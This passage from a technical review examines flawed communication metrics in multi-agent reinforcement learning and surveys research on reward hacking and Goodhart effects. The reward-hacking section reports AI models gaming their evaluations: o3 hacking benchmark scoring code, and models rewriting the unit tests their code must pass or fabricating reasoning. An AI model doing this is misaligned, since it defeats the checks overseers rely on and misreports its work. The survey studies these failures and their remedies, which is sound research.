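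Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the effect could occur whenever the action and message outputs share layers, which is a common design, but they suggest only that it may be "an occasional occurrence". Their game also made messages easy to ignore, because both agents saw both payoff tables. In the four-box game, the listener has no other information about the prize, so a symbol that reveals its location can't be redundant. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example, in which a predator that is blind by design turns towards the prey one step after a teammate finds it and broadcasts. The broadcast can't be redundant, because the predator can't see the prey, but a single episode doesn't show how often the predator would have turned that way without it.

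In the matrix-game result, speaker consistency was invalid as evidence of communication even though nobody had trained the agents on it or selected them for it, so Goodhart's law was not the cause. Training on it would probably have made the problem worse. In the two-symbol example, raising the message weight from 0.7 to 2 increases the score from 0.19 to 0.60 nats without changing any actions.

### The floor that comes from counting

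The random messages in the first table also have positive speaker consistency, because estimates from a limited number of games are biased upward. As *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains, mutual information can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, noise in the estimated probabilities can only push the estimate up.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate formula for this bias, given earlier, from a known result about entropy. An entropy estimated from n samples of a variable with r possible values is too low by about (r − 1)/2n nats, because a small sample tends to look less varied than its source. Mutual information equals H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A). With r messages and s actions, the joint entropy H(M, A) covers rs combinations, so it has the largest shortfall, and subtracting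 it pushes the result up:

bias ≈ [ (rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1) ] / 2n = (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

With 1,000 test games, this formula predicts the following scores for the random messages of Lowe and colleagues:

| Game | Predicted bias (nats) | Reported score for random messages (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 actions, 4 symbols | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 4 actions, 6 symbols | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 8 actions, 10 symbols | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

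The first two predictions match, but the third is twice the reported score, probably because agents in the largest game seldom used some of their actions. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) notes that the formula holds if every combination occurs in the data. If the agents used only four or five of the eight actions, the bias would be 0.014 to 0.018, close to the reported 0.016. The paper reporting the scores doesn't give action frequencies, but its message entropies support this explanation. Ten equally likely symbols have an entropy of 2.303 nats, and an estimate from 1,000 games should be too low by 0.0045. The reported value is 2.298, which suggests that the sample size and symbol use were as expected and the discrepancy comes from the actions.

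Bâ also describes a test for whether a score is higher than chance would produce. If messages and actions are unrelated, 2n times the estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. At the usual 5% level, the thresholds for the three games are about 0.004, 0.012 and 0.041 nats. The test assumes independent samples, such as separate one-round games. Successive steps of a long episode are not independent, so using the number of steps as n would make the threshold too low.

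Shuffling messages across games, the safeguard mentioned earlier, needs no formula and can be turned into a decision rule. For example, *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain recordings, shuffled its data 100 times and counted a neuron as informative only if its real score exceeded the highest shuffled score. It then used the average shuffled score to correct the estimate.

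Subtracting the shuffled score can remove too much. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that the bias is larger when there is less information, because more combinations of values are possible. Shuffled data contain no information, so their bias is larger than that of informative data. In the four-box game, a perfect code has a true score of 1.386 nats. With 100 games, the estimate is on average about 0.015 too low, because only four of the 16 symbol-box combinations ever occur. The shuffled score is about 0.045, so subtracting it leaves the estimate about 0.06 too low.

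Lorenz and colleagues also tested a correction that recomputes the score on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolates to an unlimited sample. With enough data, its remaining errors were mostly overestimates, while shuffling gave underestimates, so using both methods gives a reasonable range for the score.

### The floor under the published CIC values

The minimum CIC values that Lowe and colleagues report, which occur when messages have no effect, form a much higher floor that does not come from counting. They computed CIC from the agents' action probabilities over 1,000 test games, using five seeds. All values are in nats:

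| Game | Reported minimum | Reported average | Average minus minimum | Highest value the printed formula allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 actions, 4 symbols | 1.386 (ln 4) | 1.408 | 0.022 | 0.693 (ln 2) |
| 4 actions, 6 symbols | 1.792 (ln 6) | 1.797 | 0.005 | 1.386 (ln 4) |
| 8 actions, 10 symbols | 2.303 (ln 10) | 2.303 | 0.000 | 2.079 (ln 8) |

The printed formula doesn't produce these minimums. If the message has no effect, p(a | m) = p(a) for every message, so p(a, m) = p(a)p(m), and both the logarithm and the CIC are zero. Eccles and colleagues' definition, a difference between two entropies, also gives zero. The reported minimums are even higher than the maximum that the formula allows, because the CIC can't exceed the entropy of the action.

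The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but a small departure from the formula would produce exactly these numbers. If the calculation gave all M symbols equal weight and used p(a | m) instead of p(a, m) inside the logarithm, every result would be too high by ln M. If the weights were instead the speaker's message probabilities, the excess would have averaged no more than about 1.1 nats. This explanation is only an inference from the numbers, but Lowe and colleagues released their code, so anyone who wants to reproduce the values can check it there.

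Near-deterministic speakers can push CIC to zero under the printed procedure, but if the weights were equal, this can't explain the low measured influence. The scrambling experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on CIC.

The floor also affects how to read another of the paper's results, the share of games in which CIC was less than 2% above the floor. This was 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% in the three sizes of game. The floor rises with the number of symbols, so the 2% margin grows from 0.028 nats in the smallest game to 0.046 in the largest. Messages also had some effect in the smallest game. If all the influence there came from the 10.7% of games outside the margin, it would average about 0.2 nats in those games, out of a possible 0.69.

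The reported figures show no detectable influence from messages in the largest game, even though the raw average was highest there. A score therefore has to be compared with the value that the same calculation gives in the same game without communication.

### Choosing the right comparison

The choice of floor can change the conclusion. In the game with two actions, normally trained agents had a speaker consistency of about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. That score would have passed both the chi-square test and the shuffling test, because the messages and actions were related. But agents trained with scrambled messages scored 0.198. Subtracting the scrambled-message score from the normal score gives 0.004, 0.023 and −0.056 nats in the three games, and none of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

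Scoring random or shuffled messages tests whether a score reflects any relationship at all. Training agents with scrambled messages tests whether that relationship would have arisen without a listener that could use the messages. These agents are the better comparison for a claim about communication, provided that they have the same architecture, task and amount of training as the agents under test. However, training them with enough seeds to estimate the noise takes extra compute.

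A difference in task success should also be compared with the difference that can arise without communication. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), replacing all messages with zeros after training reduced the success rate of agents on a small grid from 89.4% to 88.6%. The paper concludes that the agents actively used the messages. Each condition would need about 12,000 independent test games for this gap of 0.8 percentage points to exceed two standard errors. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the rate fell from 31.89% to 30.26%, a gap that would require about 6,400 games per condition. Even a statistically clear drop could occur because the agents were not used to receiving only zeros. To check this, an evaluator could train agents with scrambled messages and then replace those messages with zeros too. If their success rate fell by as much, the original drop would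 not be evidence of communication.

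## What reinforcement learning has documented about failing proxies

In the matrix games, speaker consistency was misleading even though nobody had trained agents on it. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, researchers have trained agents on flawed scores for years and recorded the results. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high proxy reward (the score it trains on) but a low true reward (a measure of what the designer wanted).

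### Early cases

In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent trained on its score in a boat-racing game. It drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case and adds one from hardware design, in which an evolutionary search meant to build an oscillator produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

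To look for such failures, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote flawed proxy rewards for several environments. They found reward hacking in five of nine settings, according to Skalse and colleagues. One of the environments, a traffic simulation, also appears in Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, where the proxy measures vehicle speed and the true reward measures commuting time. A policy can score well on average speed by leaving a few cars stuck at a junction so that the rest flow freely.

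The failures could also be abrupt. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. More capable agents often did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, so results from a small model may be a poor guide to a larger one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true score, and smaller models trained on its labels supplied the proxy. The distance d between the trained policy and the original is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The gain in true score followed one of two formulas:

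picking the best of n samples: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the decline is less steep for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. The formulas can't predict anything about an entirely new kind of proxy until somebody measures the true score.

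### Frontier language models

Reward hacking now also occurs outside games and simulations. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a suite of research-engineering tasks. On a larger and more general suite, the rate was 0.7%. The model could see the scoring code in the RE-Bench tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. A model's hacking rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

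*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts the known cases by what the model exploits. In the simplest cases, the model exaggerates surface features that raters like, such as length or flattery. In others, it guesses the correct final answer and invents the reasoning, which works when the evaluator checks only the answer. Models have also exploited the blind spots of an automated judge or changed their environment, for example by rewriting the tests that their code must pass. Even an objective check such as a unit test can be exploited, because it covers only part of what the designer wants.

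Wang and colleagues trace all of this to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, and strong training pushes the agent toward whichever is easier to produce. Akhbari considers the evaluator the part of an automated research system most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises its score directly.

### A proxy with the wrong maximum

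A proxy can track quality closely on ordinary outputs and still score the worst output highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to favour.

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
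| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, and its correlation with quality across everything the model produces is 0.88. Someone who inspects 50 outputs has a 36% chance of never seeing output 3.

Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies each original probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results to add up to 1:

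π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/λ)

A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. Gans gives the quality at the two ends, and the formula gives the rest:

| λ | Share of output 3 | Average reward | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
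| approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, and quality rises. Once output 2 has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace output 1 with output 3. Quality falls by more than half over the last 3% of reward, and the reward column doesn't show where the decline begins.

Selection without training can have the same effect. Drawing four outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward gives an average quality of 0.84. With a hundred draws, the average falls to 0.47 because the draws almost certainly include output 3.

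### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy could never mislead. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under each function. If no such pair exists, improving one reward can never make the other worse.

In one example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

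The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but the true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, over all policies, two rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises one and lowers the other, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The average reward of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, any policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly to raise one and lower the other. Considering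 only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still contains policies whose frequencies can shift slightly in any direction without leaving it.

For any true reward and any finite list of policies with some variety, however, there is at least one informative proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. A score that would be unsafe to train on can therefore be safe for choosing among twenty already trained teams, though the theorem doesn't identify which scores are safe.

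Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies that reveal the problem would never come up in training. Their proof also assumes a reward that adds up over visits to situations, and mutual information doesn't, because it depends on the whole table of frequencies.

The definition still applies to communication metrics, because mutual information and task reward are a hackable pair. In the four-box game, suppose a speaker names the right box 90% of the time and errs evenly otherwise, with a listener that always follows the message. The symbol carries 1.37 bits and the team wins 90% of its games. Protocol D, which reports the colour of the light perfectly, carries 2 bits but wins only 25%.

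*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. For a communication metric, the natural reference is a team trained on task reward alone. The metric has failed if adding it to training produces a team that earns less task reward than this reference team.

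### Why the true reward often rises first

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The achievable lists form a solid with flat faces, and the policies that never randomise are at its corners. A reward function is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until it hits a face, then continues along that face.

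In a simple example, a robot can spend up to an hour each on vacuuming and polishing. The proxy gives 1 point per hour of vacuuming, which is its true value, and 0.5 per hour of polishing. But polishing scratches the floor, so its true value is −0.3 per hour. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two minutes of vacuuming for every minute of polishing. After an hour of vacuuming and half an hour of polishing, the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.85. Only more polishing can now raise the proxy. After another half hour of it, the proxy is 1.5 and the true reward has dropped to 0.7.

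A limit on the angle between the two rewards yields a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy gains cos φ times its maximum rate per unit of change in behaviour. The least favourable true reward lies at an angle φ + θ to the movement and starts to fall once that exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

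(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (maximum rate)

In the robot example, θ is about 43 degrees and sin θ is 0.69. The proxy rises at its maximum rate on the first leg but at only 0.45 times that rate on the second, so the rule stops training at the corner. This avoids the drop to 0.7 but doesn't find the best policy, an hour of vacuuming and no polishing.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, using proxies that ranged from nearly identical to the true reward to nearly unrelated. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 runs. This rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for any particular metric. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it has a drawback discussed below.

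### Errors with heavy tails

Unlike the geometric account, which describes the path that training takes, a statistical account describes only what a very high score implies. The earlier distinction between benign, weak and strong Goodhart effects builds on El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which treats the score as the goal plus an independent error.

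In one of their cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. Above a certain score, further increases provide no more information about the goal. An exponential error that has already passed some value is just as likely to exceed it by a given amount as it was to exceed zero by that amount, so the increase in score comes entirely from error. In this weak effect, the correlation between score and goal drops to exactly zero, but the goal doesn't fall.

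If large errors are more common, following a power law, selecting harder can lower the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping no less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal before selection. For normally distributed errors, their approximate limit for a clearly positive correlation among the survivors is far looser:

| Correlation before selection | Smallest share to keep, power-law errors | Smallest share to keep, normal errors |
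| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 2 in 100 billion |

Picking the best of a hundred teams means keeping 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995 if the errors follow a power law. An ordinary correlation coefficient from a validation study isn't enough to show whether such a selection is safe, because it gives little information about rare, extreme errors.

When a metric's error depends on the goal, an error with a lighter tail can do more damage than one with a heavier tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which poor outcomes tend to have the largest errors. For scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 if b is 3 and by 16 if b is 5. An evaluator therefore needs to know which policies the metric overrates as well as how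 heavy the tail is.

### Capability and the information in a proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) connects the harm from a flawed proxy to the agent's capability and to how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or goal is useless but rarely does much damage. An agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary reward may do far worse, because it can bring about extreme outcomes. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the performance levels of these two agents.

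Their theorem gives the least information that a proxy r̂ must contain about the true reward r* for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The mutual information on the left measures how much information the proxy carries about the designer's goal and does not involve messages between agents. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities, and it reflects the information needed to identify a good outcome. The chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome is at most p. If most outcomes are out of reach, the proxy has to rank roughly 1/p good ones so that at least one is attainable.

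The size of the bound depends on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as unrelated, whereas a reward model is useful only because it generalises.

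They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats the uninformed agent, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. In the three-output example, for instance, quality is highest at moderate pressure. But the theorem gives no method for finding a suitable proxy and pressure.

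### Remedies and their limits

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy. If the real angle is larger than assumed, the protection disappears. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal.

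That objection is strongest when the goal is hard to measure, as with human preferences. Researchers who train agents to communicate can usually measure the task reward at every checkpoint and return to the best one, so they don't need to predict when the proxy will fail. However, a gain in some other skill may hide when communication starts to deteriorate.

Another approach keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy, as the KL penalty does in the three-output example. This works only if the penalty is strong enough, and the right strength depends on the unknown error. Majka and El-Mhamdi point to an earlier proof that, with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies combine an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO, which comes from the work on correlated proxies, penalises a different distance, the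 chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (p_new − p_ref)² / p_ref

The sum covers every combination of state and action, and p is how often each policy produces that combination. Because of the division, χ² becomes large when a policy often does what the reference policy rarely does. In the three-output example, always choosing output 3 gives a χ² of 49, while always choosing output 1 gives about 1.

Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. When Liu and colleagues tried one on a language-model task, it improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If all the labellers liked the same irrelevant feature, every reward model will probably reward it.

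Liu and colleagues propose robust optimisation instead. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The inner problem has an exact solution, which turns the objective into

r · E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

where R̃ is the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and E is its average under the new one. The expression is a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations. It holds only if r is correct and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

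In the three-output example, only two sets of qualities fit the correlation of 0.88 and the original average and spread. One is the true set, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The other is 0.85, 0.61 and 1.43, in which output 3 is by far the best. The robust policy hedges by choosing output 1 about 96% of the time and output 3 about 4%. Its true quality is 0.88, slightly above the 0.86 that the best KL penalty achieves. But quality in this example is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the method guards against an impossible case. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem with a variant that considers only rewards built from a list of known features.

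In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control, a grid world and a language model, the method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on true reward. The first result is unsurprising because the method maximises worst-case return. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The method's policies had a higher average and less variation than ORPO over a wide range of levels. The weak point is still the correlation, which the researchers had to choose by trying several values. Their choices ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

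### What differs for communication

Most of these results assume one agent in a fixed environment and a proxy that stays the same during training. A communication metric depends on at least two policies, and both may be learning. CIC, for example, measures a message's influence on the listener, so training the listener can raise the speaker's score even if the speaker doesn't change. Wang and colleagues describe a similar danger in language models, where a model and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

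The geometry also changes when there are two agents. A single agent can blend two policies by tossing a coin before it starts, so its achievable behaviours form a convex shape, with no gaps or dents. Two agents can do this only if they see the same coin. For example, two perfect codes for the four-box game might never use the same symbol for the same box. If the speaker and listener each toss their own coin to choose between these codes, they choose different codes half the time and win only half their games. The guarantee for Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule therefore doesn't extend to agents that act separately.

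Keeping each agent close to a reference policy is also less reliable for a team than for a single agent. If the speaker sends the wrong symbol 10% of the time and the listener misreads 10% of symbols, the team loses nearly 19% of its games. The agents can also switch together to an entirely different code without losing any games, but a penalty on distance from the reference policies would be large.

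The other difference is that a fixed set of symbols limits the score, so the results on unlimited scores don't literally apply. But quality can still fall to its minimum, as it does in the three-output example, where the rewards all lie between 0.48 and 0.64.

The limit does help if the agents also train on task reward. In the four-box game, a perfect code for the prize maximizes both task reward and mutual information, so no other protocol can score higher under any weighting of the two. But an imperfect code can score lower than a protocol that wins less often. If each bit counts for more than about 1.04 prizes, protocol D, which wins a quarter of its games, scores higher on the combined objective than the speaker that names the right box 90% of the time.

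A larger channel weakens even the protection for perfect codes. With eight symbols, the score can reach 3 bits, but the prize's location accounts for only 2, so a speaker can get the third bit only by reporting something about the light. If messages are continuous and noiseless, the score has no upper limit, and the results on unlimited scores are relevant again.

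## Training agents to maximise mutual information

The most direct way to train on a communication metric is to add the mutual information between a speaker's messages and its observations to the objective. The speaker can then learn even while the listener ignores it. But the highest score doesn't depend on which part of the observation the messages describe, so codes for the prize's location (protocol A) and the light's colour (protocol B) both get the full 2 bits. In general, a one-to-one relabelling of either variable leaves mutual information unchanged, a standard theorem that Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) use to construct test cases in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*.

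### How irrelevant detail fills the channel

In protocol B, where the listener ignores the messages, the bonus is already at its maximum, and the task reward gives neither agent an incentive to change its behaviour. The listener gains nothing by attending to a colour unrelated to the prize, and the speaker can't affect the reward while it is being ignored.

The bonus also discourages a gradual move to a better code. Suppose the speaker names the box with probability q and the colour otherwise. The two codes use the same symbol a quarter of the time, so the information is 2 − 0.75·h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. At q = 0.5, the information falls to 1.25 bits. A speaker that happens to learn the colours first would have to accept a lower score before it could report boxes.

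With only four symbols, the two features also compete for space:

I(M; box, colour) = I(M; box) + I(M; colour | box) ≤ 2 bits

Once the channel is full, every extra bit about the colour displaces a bit about the box. A speaker could use half the channel to say whether the prize is in the first two boxes or the last two, and the other half to say whether the light is one of two colours. This speaker would get the full bonus, but even the best listener would win only half the games.

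### A signalling loss with a target

Eccles and colleagues start from the decomposition given earlier,

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where m is the speaker's message and x is everything it has seen and done so far. With a small set of symbols, both terms are easy to get. The speaker's policy gives the probability of every symbol at each step, so H(m | x) can be calculated exactly, and averaging those probabilities over a batch of games gives an estimate of H(m).

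Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues hypothesise two reasons. The first is that the best policies are deterministic in each situation, where the gradient of the entropy is infinite because the slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The second is that a speaker changing gradually from always sending X to always sending Y must pass through a point where no symbol has a probability above one half, and its entropy there is at least 1 bit. Policies with lower entropy than that form separate regions, so training that reduces entropy early can leave the speaker in whichever region it reached first, as with the speaker that learned colours before boxes.

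Their signalling loss therefore rewards varied messages overall but aims for a moderate amount of uncertainty within each situation:

L = −λ · H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

Here λ sets the balance between the two terms, and training minimises the average of L. Eccles and colleagues typically set the target at about half the maximum possible entropy, and found that results were not very sensitive to it. With four symbols, half the maximum is 1 bit, which is just enough to let a speaker switch symbols. But a speaker that exactly meets this target is noisy, and sends the right symbol only about 81% of the time if its errors are spread evenly.

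### A loss for the listener

The listening loss compares what the listener does with what it would do without messages. Eccles and colleagues run the listener's network a second time on the same observations and actions, with zeros in place of all messages received so far. They train this second output, π̄, to predict the listener's actual policy π as well as it can without the messages. The loss is then

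L = −Σ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

where x′ is the listener's history with the messages removed. The two outputs learn from different terms, so the message-blind prediction keeps trying to match the listener while the listener is rewarded for departing from it. A divergence based on logarithms would correspond more closely to the causal influence of communication, but the sum of absolute differences made training more stable.

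If four equally common symbols each name a different one of four boxes, a listener that follows them puts all its probability on one box, while the best blind prediction, made without seeing the symbol, puts a quarter on each. The absolute differences add up to 1.5. A listener that opens a different wrong box for each symbol also scores 1.5. The score can also rise without any listening if the listener's policy changes faster than the blind prediction can adjust, though that gain should disappear once the prediction catches up.

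### What the losses achieved

In the first of two experiments, the speaker and the listener each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker chose one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the digits. Without communication, the listener can be right only a tenth of the time, so Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its final average reward exceeded 0.2.

The second experiment, Treasure Hunt, took 500 steps per episode. Treasure appeared at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent could find it efficiently but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search tunnel by tunnel. Each could send one of five symbols at every step. A good run here was one with a final reward above 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel. The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition:

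| Added losses | Digit sum: good runs | Digit sum: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs | Treasure Hunt: reward in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
| signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
| both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

These are large effects on task reward, not just on the metric itself. Most policies that maximise these terms earn little reward, but the losses only have to get the agents using the channel, and the task reward can then improve the code. The order of events fits this account. The listener's potential gain from the channel rose first with the signalling loss, and the speaker's rose first with the listening loss. By contrast, a bonus for the speaker's influence on the listener produced no good runs in the digit task.

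The final digit scores also suggest that the task reward came to dominate training. The typical target for random variation in the symbols is half the maximum entropy, or about 2.2 bits for 20 symbols. A listener that is right 99% of the time needs at least 3.2 bits about the speaker's digit, which leaves at most 1.1 bits for random variation. If the experiment used the typical target, the successful speakers ended up well below it.

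The experiments provide weaker evidence about the effect of irrelevant detail. In the digit task, the speaker saw only its digit and had twice as many symbols as there are digits. Handwriting style could have competed with the digit's identity for those symbols, but the task had no separate distraction as prominent as the coloured light.

In Treasure Hunt, many pairs trained with the losses still settled on partial codes. In the median run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure was there. When it sent the symbol for "yes", the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The collector acted on this symbol. Replacing all messages after step 100 with it cut the collector's average time to reach the tunnel from 101 steps to 36.

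In the run with the highest reward, several symbols pointed to different tunnels, but none pointed to any one tunnel more than 56% of the time. The less successful pair therefore had the clearest single symbol. The collector may have learned more from sequences of symbols than from any one symbol, which a table of symbols against tunnels would not show.

### When the best behaviour is not the most correlated

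Eccles and colleagues used mutual information to get communication started. Other methods keep maximising it throughout training, on the theory that coordinated agents are correlated agents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, tested that theory on the agents' actions rather than on messages. In their example game, two agents rescue animals and share a reward that depends on which animal each one goes for:

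| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents choose A, but if one agent tries A while its partner is still choosing B, the team loses 30. Agents that have settled on B or C therefore have little reason to explore.

Mutual information doesn't help the agents choose. If both always rescue A, they earn 11, but the mutual information between their actions is zero because neither action varies. If they switch together between B and C based on a cue both can see, they earn 6 on average and the mutual information is 1 bit.

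In the experiments, where the agents' positions also varied, agents trained with two earlier methods that maximise correlation settled on inferior joint behaviour more often than agents trained with PMIC. By those methods' measures, rescuing B or C together could be at least as strongly correlated as rescuing A. Maximising the correlation can then reinforce whichever behaviour the agents learn first.

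PMIC treats good and bad episodes differently. It measures the mutual information between the state of the environment, s, and the agents' joint action, u, and keeps two stores of past episodes. Episodes with high returns compared with recent ones go into the first store, and the rest go into the second. One network learns to score state-action pairs like those in the good store, and another does the same for the bad store. The training reward at each step becomes

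r + α · I_good(s; u) − β · I_bad(s; u)

Agents therefore get a bonus for repeating patterns from their better episodes and a penalty for repeating patterns from their worse ones. When the first network was trained only on episodes in which both agents rescued A, it quickly guided new agents to do the same, and when it was trained on episodes in which both rescued C, it guided them to rescue C. When the researchers added the penalty to agents already stuck in an inferior pattern, the agents' reward gradually rose. Storing all episodes together removed the useful guidance.

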